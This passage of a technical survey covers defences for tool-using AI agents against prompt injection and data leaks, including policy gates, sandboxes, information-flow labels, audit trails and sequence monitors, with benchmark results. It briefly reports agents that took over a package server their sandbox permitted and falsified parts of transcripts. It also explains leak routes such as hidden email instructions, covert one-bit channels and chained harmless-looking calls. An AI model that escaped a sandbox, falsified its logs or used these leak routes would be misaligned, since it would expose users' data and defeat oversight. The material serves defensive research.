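The difficulty is clear from *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which builds a gate for the coding toolkit Pi. Pi has four built-in tools: read, write, edit and bash. The first three take a file path, so a rule can restrict them to one folder. Bash is a shell and takes any command. The gate recognises simple reading commands such as grep and ls, but a command that runs a script can do whatever the script does. If the policy allows the agent to edit report.py and then run it, the agent can run any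 code it writes into that file.

The gate in *Authority Is Not a String* sets an upper limit on the agent's authority before the agent reads any project files, so text injected into those files cannot influence the limit. Somebody must still decide how much authority a coding task needs.

### Other weaknesses of gates

A gate on tool calls does not check the agent's answer to the user. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for this, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge the limit. EchoLeak put the stolen data in Copilot's answer, which such a gate would not have checked.

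A gate also cannot stop actions that do not pass through it. AWS's gateway checks only the calls that a company routes through it. Progent can run as a separate proxy without changes to the agent's code, but the proxy does not cover tools built into the agent. If the supplier agent had a shell and could read the mailbox password, it could connect directly to the mail server, bypassing the rule on send_mail. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan argues for keeping such credentials away from the agent.

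**Rules written by a model.** The gate applies such rules consistently, but the model may write different ones each time. *Ajar* (2026) tests this by presenting five AgentDojo defences with calls that a task requires and calls that exceed it. For each defence it calculates two numbers:

- leakage, the share of excess calls that the defence allows, weighted by how harmful they are
- sufficiency, the share of required calls that it allows

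Leakage varied with the model that made the decisions, and even between runs on identical input, but the ranking of the defences stayed largely the same. Two defences with almost equal leakage differed by 37 percentage points in the share of harmless tasks the agent completed, so a strict gate does not have to be especially disruptive.

*Extending the Formalism* also warns that an attacker's text could lead Progent's model to loosen the rules. The solver in Progent's May 2026 version addresses this, as long as someone reviews the expansions.

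AgentDojo may also be too easy a test of automatic rule-writing. *AgentDyn* (2026), a newer benchmark, includes longer tasks. According to *StepGuard* (2026), it also includes helpful instructions from third parties. Alice's to-do list was an instruction of this kind. A gate that treated every instruction in an email as an attack would be safe but could not finish that task.

Rules also become outdated. If a supplier changes its address, the gate sends its messages to a clerk until somebody corrects the record. People notice that quickly because work stops, but they are less likely to notice a permission that an agent no longer needs. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes checking each call from maintaining least privilege over the lifetime of a permission. If a user clicks "Always allow" in MiniScope for one task, every later call within that scope passes the check, even if the new task doesn't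 need that permission.

Extensions add to this work. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 published skills, which are packages of instructions and code that give agents new abilities. It confirmed that 6,590 of them, nearly 10%, could take actions beyond what the user's task required. A company that installs skills freely would have to review its rules each time it added one.

### What sandboxes and network limits add

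The operating system or a virtual machine enforces a sandbox's limits on files, processes and network connections, so the limits still apply after a shell command starts a script. If a coding agent's sandbox contains one project and no passwords, a malicious report.py can damage the project but cannot read the employee's mail.

NVIDIA's open-source program OpenShell starts each agent inside such an environment. The harness, its tools and any local MCP servers run within the same limits, and a sub-agent cannot receive more authority than the maximum set for it. NVIDIA recommends that an agent writing code with disposable data have restricted network access and no production credentials. For an agent that changes production systems, it also recommends independent checks, and a person's approval for high-impact actions.

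Network limits are usually a list of permitted destinations. The supplier agent's list would include the model provider, the mail server, the invoice database and a few courier sites. If the agent tried to submit account numbers to the free checking service, the network limit would block it even if the rule on fetch_url contained a mistake.

Every permitted destination is still a possible way out. OpenAI's agents took over the package server their sandbox allowed them to use, and EchoLeak sent data out through a permitted Microsoft service. Even a sandbox without such flaws must let the supplier agent reach the mail server, and the sandbox cannot distinguish the email that warns Hartmann from any other reply.

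## Labels that follow the data

A harness could stop the email that warns Hartmann if it tracked where the email's contents came from. The note about the fraud review is for finance staff only, so whatever the agent writes after reading it should stay with them too. Information-flow control enforces such rules by giving each piece of data a label, copying the label to anything derived from that data, and comparing the label with the destination before the data leaves.

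### How labels combine

Computer scientist Dorothy Denning described the underlying mathematics in 1976. Her labels form a lattice, an ordered set in which any two labels have a combined label just strict enough for both. When a program derives something from two sources, the result gets their combined label.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, use a lattice built from two marks, U for untrusted and S for secret. Each piece of data has neither mark, one of them or both. Text derived from a secret file and an outsider's email has both. Data may flow to a destination only if the destination accepts every mark on it:

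marks on the data ⊆ marks the destination accepts

A public web page does not accept data labelled S, so secret data cannot go there. If a tool that deletes records does not accept data labelled U, nothing an outsider wrote can influence a deletion. This check depends only on where the text came from, so, like a policy gate, it works without recognising an attack.

A single mark for secrecy is too crude for the supplier agent, since each supplier may read its own records but not another's. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes labels that list the permitted readers instead. A label is then a pair (R, t), where R is the set of people who may read the data and t is its level of trust. Combining two labels keeps only the readers they share and the lower level of trust:

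(R₁, t₁) ⊔ (R₂, t₂) = (R₁ ∩ R₂, min(t₁, t₂))

The harness may send data with the label (R, t) to a set of recipients D only if D ⊆ R.

### The supplier agent with labels

When Hartmann asks why its payment is late, the agent reads four things:

| What the agent reads | Permitted readers | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| The company's instructions | Anyone | Trusted |
| Hartmann's email | Finance, Hartmann | Untrusted |
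| Hartmann's invoice record | Finance, Hartmann | Trusted |
| The note about the fraud review | Finance | Trusted |

The harness updates the label of the whole conversation as the run proceeds:

1. After the instructions and the email, the label is ({Finance, Hartmann}, untrusted).
2. The agent calls query_invoices, which returns the invoice record. The label stays the same.
3. The tool also returns the note. Since {Finance, Hartmann} ∩ {Finance} = {Finance}, the label becomes ({Finance}, untrusted).
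4. The agent asks to send Hartmann an explanation. Hartmann is not in {Finance}, so the harness blocks the message.

The same check stops the bank details from being stolen and the payment history from being sent to the wrong recipient, because in both cases the recipient is not one of the data's permitted readers.

Trust requires more care, because if send_mail were blocked whenever the agent had read anything untrusted, the agent could never answer an email. Microsoft's sample policy for a chat tool would suit send_mail better. It allows a message if every recipient is already allowed to read the content, or if the run contains nothing untrusted. Otherwise, a person must approve it. Under this policy, the explanation to Hartmann would go to a clerk for approval.

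All of this depends on accurate labels. If query_invoices labeled the whole record, including the note, as an ordinary invoice, the explanation would pass the check.

### Why labels spread

When an ordinary program multiplies a price by a quantity, the result depends only on those two values, so it needs only their labels. But each word a language model writes may depend on anything in its input, and nobody can reliably establish that a particular sentence made no use of the note. To guarantee that nothing leaks, the harness must give everything the model writes the combined label of everything it has read. This means that once the agent has read the note, it cannot even tell Hartmann "We have received your message."

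Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, prove that this process runs in one direction only. In the notation above, if a run starts with label L₀ and the agent then reads items with labels a₁ to aₙ, the label becomes

L₀ ⊔ a₁ ⊔ a₂ ⊔ … ⊔ aₙ

Each new item the agent reads either leaves the label unchanged or makes it stricter. With five possible readers and two levels of trust, the label can tighten at most six times, by which point the agent may be unable to write to anyone.

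Two harmless emails are enough to cause the problem. If the agent reads a message from Hartmann and then one from another supplier, only the finance department is allowed to read both, so the agent can no longer reply to either supplier. Running the agent separately for each message, which the policy gate also required, avoids this if the harness clears the history between runs. Summarizing the history does not help, because the summary inherits the labels of the text it replaces.

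Another option is to copy labels only from the inputs that seem to have influenced an answer. This keeps more actions available, but if the estimate misses an influential input, the harness may release a secret.

### CaMeL and FIDES

Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, limit the spread by keeping some data away from the main model. Both use a pattern that the programmer Simon Willison calls the dual LLM. The main model plans the work and requests tool calls but does not read untrusted text directly. A second, quarantined model reads that text and returns values but has no tools.

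In CaMeL, the planning model writes a short program, and an interpreter runs it while tracking labels. For the supplier agent, the program might extract an invoice number from the email, look up the payment date and send that date to the supplier. The quarantined model would read the hidden line about bank details but could not add a step to the program, though it could still return the wrong invoice number. Because the interpreter labels individual variables instead of the whole conversation, a secret in one variable does not restrict the others.

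This works best when the planner can choose the steps in advance. It would not suit the emailed to-do list in Progent's example, because the planner cannot write the program without the contents of the list.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, which keeps the usual agent loop but labels data by secrecy and trust. It checks the labels before tool calls and can hide information from the main model. In Microsoft's version, the main model receives a short reference such as var_17 in place of an untrusted email. It can then use a quarantined model to summarise the email, or reveal the text and take on its stricter label. Keeping the text hidden requires a second model call and limits the agent to a summary.

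Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking part of the AgentDojo benchmark and compared it with Randori, their own agent. They built Randori in the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language in which every value has a label. The test had 16 tasks and nine injection attacks, each repeated three times.

| Model and system | Tasks completed without attacks (of 48) | Successful attacks, among attacked runs counted |
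|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Randori | 36 | 2 of 432 |
| GPT-5.2, CaMeL without policy checks | 32 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2, CaMeL with policy checks | 18 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5, Randori | 31 | 0 of 432 |
| MiMo-v2.5, CaMeL without policy checks | 34 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5, CaMeL with policy checks | 18 | 0 of 357 |

Turning on CaMeL's checks cut the number of completed tasks by almost half and prevented only a handful of attacks, because few succeeded even without the checks. The size of that drop is uncertain because the sample was only 16 tasks. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL's completion rate was 37.5% ± 26.6 points with the checks and 66.7% ± 23.4 points without them (95% confidence intervals). Randori, whose developers ran the comparison, implements only some of CaMeL's policies.

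AgentDojo may no longer be a useful test of such defences on the newest models. Kravchenko and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna 160 times in AgentDojo's office environment without defences, and the model never followed the injected instructions. If no attack succeeds without labels, the test cannot measure how many attacks the labels stop.

### Leaks through decisions and small values

A program can reveal a secret without sending it. The following program, adapted from an example by Garby and colleagues, tells an outsider whether Hartmann is under review:

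```
clear   = True
send_it = True
if under_review:            # secret
    clear = False
if clear:
    send_it = False
if send_it:
    send_mail(outsider, "yes")
```

If Hartmann is under review, the program sets clear to False, and CaMeL marks clear as secret. The next condition fails, so the program skips the line that would change send_it. CaMeL tightens a variable's label only when the program changes that variable, so send_it remains public and the email goes out. If Hartmann is not under review, the program sets send_it to False and sends nothing. The outsider learns the secret from whether an email arrives.

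CaMeL has a second gap, in the code around its interpreter. When a program fails, an ordinary loop prompts the model for another, and this loop does not track labels. A secret can affect whether a policy check stops a program, so an attacker who can cause repeated attempts could extract the secret one bit at a time.

FIDES does not track secrets through decisions of this kind. It also has an option to let small values, such as yes or no, pass a policy check, although its designers left it off in their own evaluation. A value with *n* possibilities can reveal at most log₂ *n* bits, so a yes or no reveals at most one bit, but that is enough to disclose that Hartmann is under review. Garby and colleagues object that nobody can tell from a given run whether such a value was harmless or a leak.

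In the LLMbda calculus, variables never change after the program sets them, so this problem can arise only in the conversation with the model. The interpreter halts the program if a secret condition is about to add something to a public conversation. Garby and colleagues prove that changing a secret cannot change the probabilities of what an uncleared observer sees, except by affecting whether the program finishes. If it fails to finish with probability d₁ for one secret and d₂ for another, the statistical distance Δ between the visible results satisfies

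Δ ≤ (d₁ + d₂) / 2

If these probabilities are 2% and 4%, for example, the distance is at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. A program counts as unfinished if a policy check stops it. The researchers checked the proof with Lean, software that verifies each step of a mathematical argument. The guarantee covers programs that the model writes during a run, but it holds only if the company labelled its data correctly.

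### Who may lower a label

An agent that could never lower a label would be of little use. Declassification lets more people read something, and endorsement lets a program treat untrusted data as trusted. Whoever controls these operations can undo much of the protection.

The LLMbda calculus has an explicit command for endorsing data. Suppose a quarantined model sorts an email into one of four categories, and the program endorses the category so it can appear in the subject line of a reply. The sender can influence which category appears, which is two bits of information, but cannot put any other text there. Garby and colleagues prove that endorsing data cannot make a secret public.

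Randori's planning model decides what to endorse before it reads any outside data, so an attacker cannot use an injected instruction to request an exception. The exceptions raised the number of tasks Randori completed from 30 to 36 with the model Qwen3.7-plus, and from 26 to 31 with MiMo-v2.5. No attack succeeded with either model, with or without the exceptions.

Microsoft's sample policy applies a similar principle, called robust declassification, to secrets. An outsider's email cannot trigger the disclosure of a secret to new readers. Every run of the supplier agent begins with such an email, so a person must approve each such disclosure.

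FLOWSEAL, a system by Shim and colleagues, lets a language model make some of these decisions. It labels records by owner, and anything derived from several records requires permission for all of them. A fixed program intercepts every attempt to write or share. If the recipient lacks permission, a separate model receives only the protected records and the proposed text, and answers SAFE or BLOCKED. This would let the agent acknowledge Hartmann's message even after reading the note. A record's owner can also consent to its release.

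The researchers devised attacks that disguise a request for secrets as ordinary work. In one, the attacker asks the agent to fill in its part of a shared page. In another, the attacker lists true and false statements about a patient and asks the agent to delete the false ones, so the remaining statements reveal the patient's condition.

Tests of FLOWSEAL covered 105 scenarios, each run three times. Against an earlier defence that only gave the model instructions, the shared-page attack exposed 52.2% of the secret items and the deletion attack exposed 75.6%. With FLOWSEAL, these figures fell to 0.5% and 2.3%. In a smaller test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the deletion attack exposed 34.7% of items under another defence and none under FLOWSEAL.

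FLOWSEAL completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative, but these tasks did not require the agent to disclose secrets. When disclosure was the right outcome and the owner was willing to consent, FLOWSEAL released only 32.7% of the items, while the alternatives released 61% to 86%. It asked for consent less often, so some legitimate requests went unanswered. Under the shared-page attack, each run with FLOWSEAL cost $0.109 on average, up from $0.092 without a defence, and took 37% longer.

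Most of FLOWSEAL's usefulness depends on the model that answers SAFE or BLOCKED. When Shim and colleagues replaced the model with a rule that always answered BLOCKED, the agent completed no harmless tasks, partly because the owners in that test ignored requests for consent. With a rule that always answered SAFE, 24.9% of the items leaked under the shared-page attack. FLOWSEAL's security proof does not cover the model's mistakes. The proof also excludes prompt injection, so FLOWSEAL's results do not show how it would handle the hidden line in the supplier's email.

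### Recovering after a block

A blocked agent often repeats the same request or gives up. APPA, the system that Kravchenko and colleagues built, instead gives the agent a list of permitted ways to continue. Three of them help when the label is too strict:

- **A ruling.** A person or an automatic rule approves one exact call. The label does not change, so the next call needs its own approval.
- **A cleaned copy.** An approved program removes the sensitive parts, and the copy receives a less strict label.
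- **A child branch.** The agent reads the sensitive material in a temporary copy of the conversation, which the harness then discards. Only values in a form fixed beforehand may return, such as a ticket number or a choice from a list.

A child branch starts with the main conversation's label, so the agent cannot use a branch to escape a restriction that already applies. It has to open the branch before it reads the secret. In one of APPA's test tasks, which closely resembles the Hartmann case, the agent must answer a bank customer's support question and file an internal report on the customer's suspicious transactions without revealing the investigation. If it reads the transactions and writes the report in a branch, it can still email the customer from the main conversation.

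An injected instruction could make the branch return a correctly formatted but false value, for example by rating a serious problem as minor. The company must decide in advance whether to trust the values the branch returns.

APPA also handles tools that read and send data in a single call. Before the agent calls a tool that fetches a confidential file and emails it, the conversation might not contain any secrets yet, so a check of the conversation's current label alone would allow the call. APPA also includes the label that the tool is expected to add in this check. After the call, it checks the result before showing it to the model.

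Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA on AgentThreatBench, an existing benchmark of 24 tasks, and Bench-Corp, 20 office tasks they designed. They used three models, and in half the runs a prompt encouraged the agent to follow instructions it found in text. The ranges below cover all models and prompts.

| Test and system | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| AgentThreatBench, unmodified agent | 83–98% | 12–67% |
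| AgentThreatBench, two FIDES set-ups | 24–74% | 0–31% |
| AgentThreatBench, APPA | 64–77% | 0% |
| Bench-Corp, APPA with a permissive policy | 88–93% | 30–38% |
| Bench-Corp, two FIDES set-ups | 36–46% | 26–35% |
| Bench-Corp, APPA | 87–91% | 0% |

No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs protected by APPA, though these runs repeated the same 44 tasks. APPA barely reduced task completion on Bench-Corp. On AgentThreatBench, the completion rate was 14 to 28 percentage points lower than for an unmodified agent with the same model and prompt. Some of that loss came from scoring rules that required an exact phrase. The paper does not report how much APPA increases running time or expense.

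The comparison with FIDES is less informative because Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the FIDES policies themselves and did not include several rules that Bench-Corp tests, such as who may receive a particular document. In a separate check, both FIDES set-ups blocked all 30 permitted deliveries and all 30 forbidden ones because their policies did not connect each record with its permitted readers. APPA blocked the forbidden deliveries and completed 24 of the permitted ones. FIDES might have matched this result with a different policy.

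Removing parts of APPA gives better evidence that its recovery features help. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the full system completed 88% of Bench-Corp tasks. Completion fell to 56.5% without child branches and to 35% without the list of ways to continue. No attack succeeded against any of these versions, so the recovery features made the agent more useful with no measured loss of security.

### Tracing data after a run

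After an agent sends an email, a company may need to find out where the email's contents came from. *Ghost in the Agent* presents NeuroTaint, which reconstructs the path of the data from the records of the agent's run. It can alert an investigator but cannot block the email.

NeuroTaint first looks for copied or reworded text. If it finds none, it tests whether a source influenced the agent's decision. It replaces the source in the record with a neutral sentence, such as "No relevant information found", and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call. NeuroTaint doesn't rerun the agent, so the model's answer is only a prediction. For the theft of bank details, NeuroTaint would replace the supplier's email and ask whether the agent would still have retrieved every supplier's account number.

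NeuroTaint also follows data that an agent stores and later reuses. In one scenario, an agent saves a confidential financial forecast in its memory and includes it in a report three days later. A harness that discards its labels at the end of each run would treat the forecast as new data.

The test, TaintBench, has 400 scenarios on 20 agent frameworks, and in half of them data flows from a source to a sensitive action. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms, while FIDES found 108 and raised 106. The audit took an average of 0.25 seconds per unit of execution, and it doesn't slow the agent because it runs afterwards.

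These results overstate the difference between the systems. NeuroTaint's developers built the test, and 40 of FIDES's 92 misses came from four of the 20 frameworks, where it flagged nothing. This suggests a problem with how the developers connected FIDES to those frameworks. Many of FIDES's false alarms also occur because it is meant to guarantee secrecy, so it has to assume that data may have flowed whenever a path exists.

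NeuroTaint found a smaller share of flows when a stronger model ran the agent. Its recall was 54.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 93.5% with GPT-4.1 mini. Part of the difference is probably because the stronger model refused to carry out some attacks, which left no flow to find.

### Labels in products

Microsoft has included FIDES, an information-flow control system, in Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), published on 20 May, describes FIDES as experimental, and developers must switch it on. Microsoft also worked with GitHub to add experimental support to GitHub Copilot's command-line program, a widely used agent harness. That support is also off by default and, as of June, enforced policies only for selected tools from GitHub's own MCP server.

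GitHub's server can label files from public projects as public and untrusted, and files from private projects as private and trusted. These labels address an attack that researchers demonstrated in 2025. An outsider posts a problem report in a public project and asks for information from a private one. An agent with access to both projects reads the private information and publishes it in a reply. With labels, the harness blocks the reply because the run contains both private and untrusted data.

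Microsoft's prototype sends labels in a spare field of each MCP request and result. A server that provides send_mail could then check who may read the text it receives. Servers and harnesses that don't support labels ignore the field, so companies can introduce labels gradually.

According to Microsoft's documentation, FIDES uses ordinary code to compare the labels before a tool runs. This contradicts Shim and colleagues, who write that FIDES leaves enforcement to the language model. Developers can choose to block a call that violates the policy or let a person decide whether to allow it. They can also record labels without enforcing them, to learn how often a policy would interrupt useful work.

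The main practical risk is missing labels. According to the May announcement, output from an unlabelled tool counts as trusted and public. The documentation gives a safer default of untrusted and public, which protects only against injected instructions. If the company forgot to label query_invoices, the harness would treat every supplier's bank details as public, and the secrecy check would let the agent send them to anyone.

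## Judging the whole sequence of actions

Even if a company forgot to label its invoice database, it could limit a leak by counting the records its agent sends. Suppose the company's outside auditor occasionally asks for a supplier's record, and the policy gate lets the agent send the auditor one record per message. Each message is harmless on its own. But if an attacker takes over the auditor's mailbox and asks about all 400 suppliers, the agent can send every record, because the gate checks each message separately. A counter with a limit of 20 records a day would block the twenty-first.

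The limit still lets 20 records leak, and it will also stop the agent when the auditor has a good reason to need 50, unless a clerk can raise it. The counter must also keep its count between runs. If the harness starts a new run for each incoming message, a counter that resets with each run will never get past one, even after 400 requests.

A check on a single call can also miss where the call's arguments came from. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs of a banking agent that make the same three calls: read the inbox, look up past transactions, and send money. In the first run, the recipient's account number appears among the past transactions. In the second, it appears only in an attacker's email. To tell the payments apart, a check needs the results of the earlier calls. Attackers can exploit single-call checks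 by combining calls that look harmless individually. STAC, a benchmark with 483 recorded attacks of this kind, has reported success rates above 90%.

### What the record must contain

A rule about a sequence needs a reliable record of that sequence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, survey 71 works on recording what agents do and working out which information led to which action. For the supplier agent, a useful trajectory record has at least six parts:

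| What the harness records | Example from the run about invoice 4471 | A rule that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| The request | The supplier's email | Reply only to the supplier who asked |
| Each tool call | query_invoices, then send_mail | Look up the invoice before replying |
| The arguments | The recipient and the supplier number | Send at most 20 records a day to one recipient |
| The results | The payment date, and whether the call succeeded | Pay only accounts that a lookup has returned |
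| Identities | The agent, the run and the person it works for | Add up the counts from separate runs |
| The time | 14:02 on 7 October | Ignore approvals older than 24 hours |

Kekatos and colleagues propose a longer list of twelve fields for each event. It includes a reference to any approval, the state of the affected object before and after the call, and how far the company trusts the source. They think this would add little overhead, because the harness already has the information when it runs a tool.

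The harness or the tool server must write the record, not the model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues distinguish entries by how they arise. The harness can directly record that query_invoices ran and what it returned, while a person or a program such as NeuroTaint judges afterwards whether the result influenced the reply. The agent's own explanation is the weakest evidence, since a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on a stored note it never mentions. A rule that blocks calls should therefore rely on what the harness recorded, not the model's explanation.

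The record also needs protection after the harness has written it. OpenAI's agents falsified parts of some transcripts in 2026. SANS and AWS recommend keeping every prompt, tool call and response in storage that nobody can alter, according to Help Net Security. Few systems seem to go that far. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that the descriptions of the recording systems they reviewed did not mention signatures or other protection against tampering. They chose works by following citations from 15 starting papers, so they may have missed better-protected systems. A full record of the supplier agent's runs would also contain suppliers' bank details, so the company would have to guard it as carefully as the database.

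### Counters, required order and state machines

A counter is the simplest sequence rule, but whoever writes the rule must decide what to count. APPA, the system by Kravchenko and colleagues, adds only successful calls to the history it uses to check the rules. That works for a limit on records sent or money spent, but not for a limit on password guesses, because every wrong guess is a failed call and so is not counted.

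**Required order.** Some calls are safe only after another call has succeeded. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, give the example of a shop's customer-service agent that must identify a customer before opening an order. Their rule for get_order_details has three conditions:

1. An earlier call to find_user_id_by_email succeeded.
2. The customer it found is the owner of the order.
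3. The order exists.

The second condition stops an attacker from logging in as themselves and then reading somebody else's order. The monitor must query the shop's database to check this condition, since the trajectory may not contain the name of the order's owner.

When a rule blocks a call because a required step is missing, the agent can fix the problem by carrying out that step. It has no such remedy when the rule blocks the call because of something that has already happened, since past events stay in the history. Kravchenko and colleagues therefore let only an authorised person or rule make an exception in such cases.

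**State machines.** A state machine remembers one fact about the run, its current state, and changes it when certain events occur. The following machine blocks messages to outsiders once a run has read both secret and untrusted material:

| State | What the run has read | Next state after secret material | Next state after untrusted material | Messages to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Neither kind | Secret | Untrusted | Allowed |
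| Secret | Only secret material | Secret | Both | Allowed |
| Untrusted | Only untrusted material | Both | Untrusted | Allowed |
| Both | Both kinds | Both | Both | Blocked |

Every run starts in Clean, and a run that reaches Both stays there. When the supplier agent opens the email with the hidden line, the run moves to Untrusted. When query_invoices returns the bank details, the run moves to Both, and the harness blocks the message to the attacker.

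The same thing happens when the agent answers a legitimate question about invoice 4471, because it again reads an outsider's email and then confidential records. The company would need an exception for replies to the supplier on file, or a clerk who approves each reply. The machine is better suited to an agent that researches on the web and in internal files but rarely writes to outsiders. It also does not prevent mistakes in the Secret state, where the agent may still send a confidential file to the wrong person.

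The machine is in effect a coarse version of data labels. It does not record who may read each item, so it is easier to set up but blocks more. SANS and AWS advise against giving one agent sensitive data, untrusted content and a way to reach outsiders. The machine is less strict, since an agent can have all three as long as no single run combines them.

### What a monitor can enforce from the past alone

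A monitor has to decide about each call before it knows what the agent will do next. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out which rules such a monitor can enforce. The monitors in the paper watch a program's steps and stop the program when it is about to break a rule. One example, a two-state version of the machine above, forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file.

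The argument has three steps:

1. The monitor observes one run, so its verdict can depend only on that run and not on what the program might have done in others.
2. The program may stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot let a forbidden beginning pass in the hope that later steps will make up for it.
3. The monitor must reject a forbidden run after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet these conditions are called safety properties. Let Γ be the set of acceptable runs, σ any run, and σ[..i] its first *i* steps. Γ is a safety property if

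σ ∉ Γ ⇒ there is an *i* such that σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ for every continuation τ

In other words, every unacceptable run breaks the rule at a specific step, and no later step can undo the violation. The limit of 20 records qualifies, because a run breaks it at the twenty-first record. Required order and the four-state machine also qualify. Basin (2012) gives history-based access rules as a typical example.

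The rule "The agent must answer every supplier" isn't a safety property, because an agent that hasn't answered yet may still do so later in the run. Adding a one-hour deadline makes the rule a safety property, but the monitor still cannot enforce it, because the deadline will pass even if the monitor stops the agent. A harness can partly compensate by reminding the agent of unfinished duties before the run ends, although the agent may ignore the reminder.

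Secrecy in general cannot be judged from the record of a single run. Suppose Hartmann, the supplier under review for fraud, receives the message "We have received your email." The message reveals the review if the agent sends it only to suppliers under review and gives everyone else a payment date, but it reveals nothing if the agent sends it to every supplier. The record of Hartmann's run can be identical in both cases, because it doesn't show what the agent would have written if Hartmann had not been under review.

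A monitor can still protect a secret by enforcing a stricter rule, such as blocking every message to Hartmann once the agent has read the note about the review. Fred Schneider points out that the stricter rule may also forbid harmless runs. So the over-blocking that labels cause is not just a fault of particular products, although a better rule can reduce it.

The result holds only for a reference monitor, one that the program cannot bypass or tamper with. A rule against sending messages therefore works only if its author has identified every way to send one, including requesting a web address through fetch_url.

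### Tests on known procedures

Sequence rules work well when a company already has a written procedure. Kamath and colleagues tested their system, Agent-C, on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. Agent-C checks each proposed call, and sometimes a partly written one, against the rules, taking into account the run so far. If the call would break a rule, Agent-C makes the model generate another.

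Without a monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in 77.4% of cases and GPT-5 in 83.7%. With Agent-C, both figures rose to 100%, which mainly confirms that the program works, since its design guarantees this result. The share of tasks completed within the rules also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. This increase is more informative because it shows that the monitor did not achieve compliance by stopping useful work.

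Two other defences gave weaker results. On models that anyone can download, DynaGuard, which uses a language model to judge the agent's output, raised the average compliance rate from 38% without a monitor to 74%. AgentSpec, the rule language by Wang and colleagues, raised it to 82%. In one run, the agent under DynaGuard disclosed a customer's order without first identifying the customer, an error that a required-order rule prevents.

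In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) present ContrAgent, which turns written rules into state machines with counters. They tested it on SOPBench, a set of permitted and forbidden customer-service tasks in seven fields, including banking and healthcare. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Protection | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Median extra time per task |
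|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | None |
| The procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| A second model that judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The second model blocked as many forbidden tasks as ContrAgent but also prevented most of the permitted ones. The procedure in the prompt was less effective on a weaker model, blocking only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. The gap was wider for long procedures. When a procedure had ten or more conditions, an agent that relied on the prompt completed 18% of permitted tasks, compared with at least 77% under ContrAgent.

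This was a favourable test for ContrAgent, because the researchers derived its rules from the procedures the benchmark uses for scoring. Xiao and Liu also belong to Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of that company's open-source software. The results support using such rules where the procedure is explicit, but they do not measure how well a company would write its own rules.

Breaking a rule also does not always cause harm. When Xiao and colleagues checked recorded customer-service runs against 37 rules, 97–99% of Claude 3.7's successful runs violated a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. A company that blocked every violation would have stopped nearly all of these successful runs over a formality.

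### Tests on attacks

Detecting attacks is harder, because nobody has written down in advance what they will look like. Kekatos and colleagues tested how well a few general rules could detect them. They replayed previously recorded agent runs through MonPoly, an existing program that checks sequences of events against logical formulas. Five rules required earlier approval for deleting things, switching off protection, moving money, sending data out, and operating devices or changing settings.

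| Recorded runs | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| STAC attacks | 71.8% of 483 |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o | 70.1% of 1,931 |
| Harmless AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o | 29.3% of 123 |
| Unsafe runs in R-Judge, a collection of labelled agent records | 23.6% of 301 |
| Safe runs in R-Judge | 16.3% of 270 |

The rules flagged too many harmless runs to be used for blocking, and Kekatos and colleagues recommend them only for choosing which runs a person should review. The problem was clearest in banking, where the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs, because moving money is the banking agent's job.

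These figures are weak evidence for or against judging sequences. An AgentDojo run contains one user message and no chance to approve anything, so the condition "unless somebody approved it earlier" never applied. The rules only flagged risky kinds of action, as a list of keywords would have. In τ-bench, which simulates conversations with customers, 52.5% of 1,980 runs contained an approval before the agent changed anything. The rules might work better on such runs, but τ-bench includes no labelled attacks to test them on.

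A more specific rule did use the history. It flags a payment to *p* only if *p* has not appeared in earlier account data:

transfer(p) ∧ ¬◆ known_payee(p)

The symbol ◆ means "at some earlier point in the run." In the banking tests, this rule flagged 24% of harmless runs, compared with 44% for a rule that flagged every payment. It also detected fewer successful attacks, 70.0% compared with 79.2%. The false-positive rates come from only 25 harmless GPT-4o runs, but the improvement also appeared across 700 harmless banking runs with many models, where the more specific rule removed 75 false positives and added none. Kekatos and colleagues also found that an attacker could plant text that made an unknown payee look familiar. They fixed this by trusting only answers to lookups that the agent had actually made.

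Translating real tool calls into the terms of a rule can also introduce errors. In an early version, the keyword "ack", short for acknowledge, also matched tools with "slack" in their names. Inviting someone to a Slack channel therefore counted as an approval and silenced every later alert in the run. Detection on AgentDojo rose from 61.6% to 70.1% after this and a similar mistake were corrected.

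The five rules often gave little warning. They fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of successful AgentDojo attacks, usually one call ahead. In another 17.7%, they fired only at that call. An alert to an analyst would probably come too late in either case. A harness that checks the rule before running the call could still stop the attack, although a replay cannot show what the agent would have tried next.

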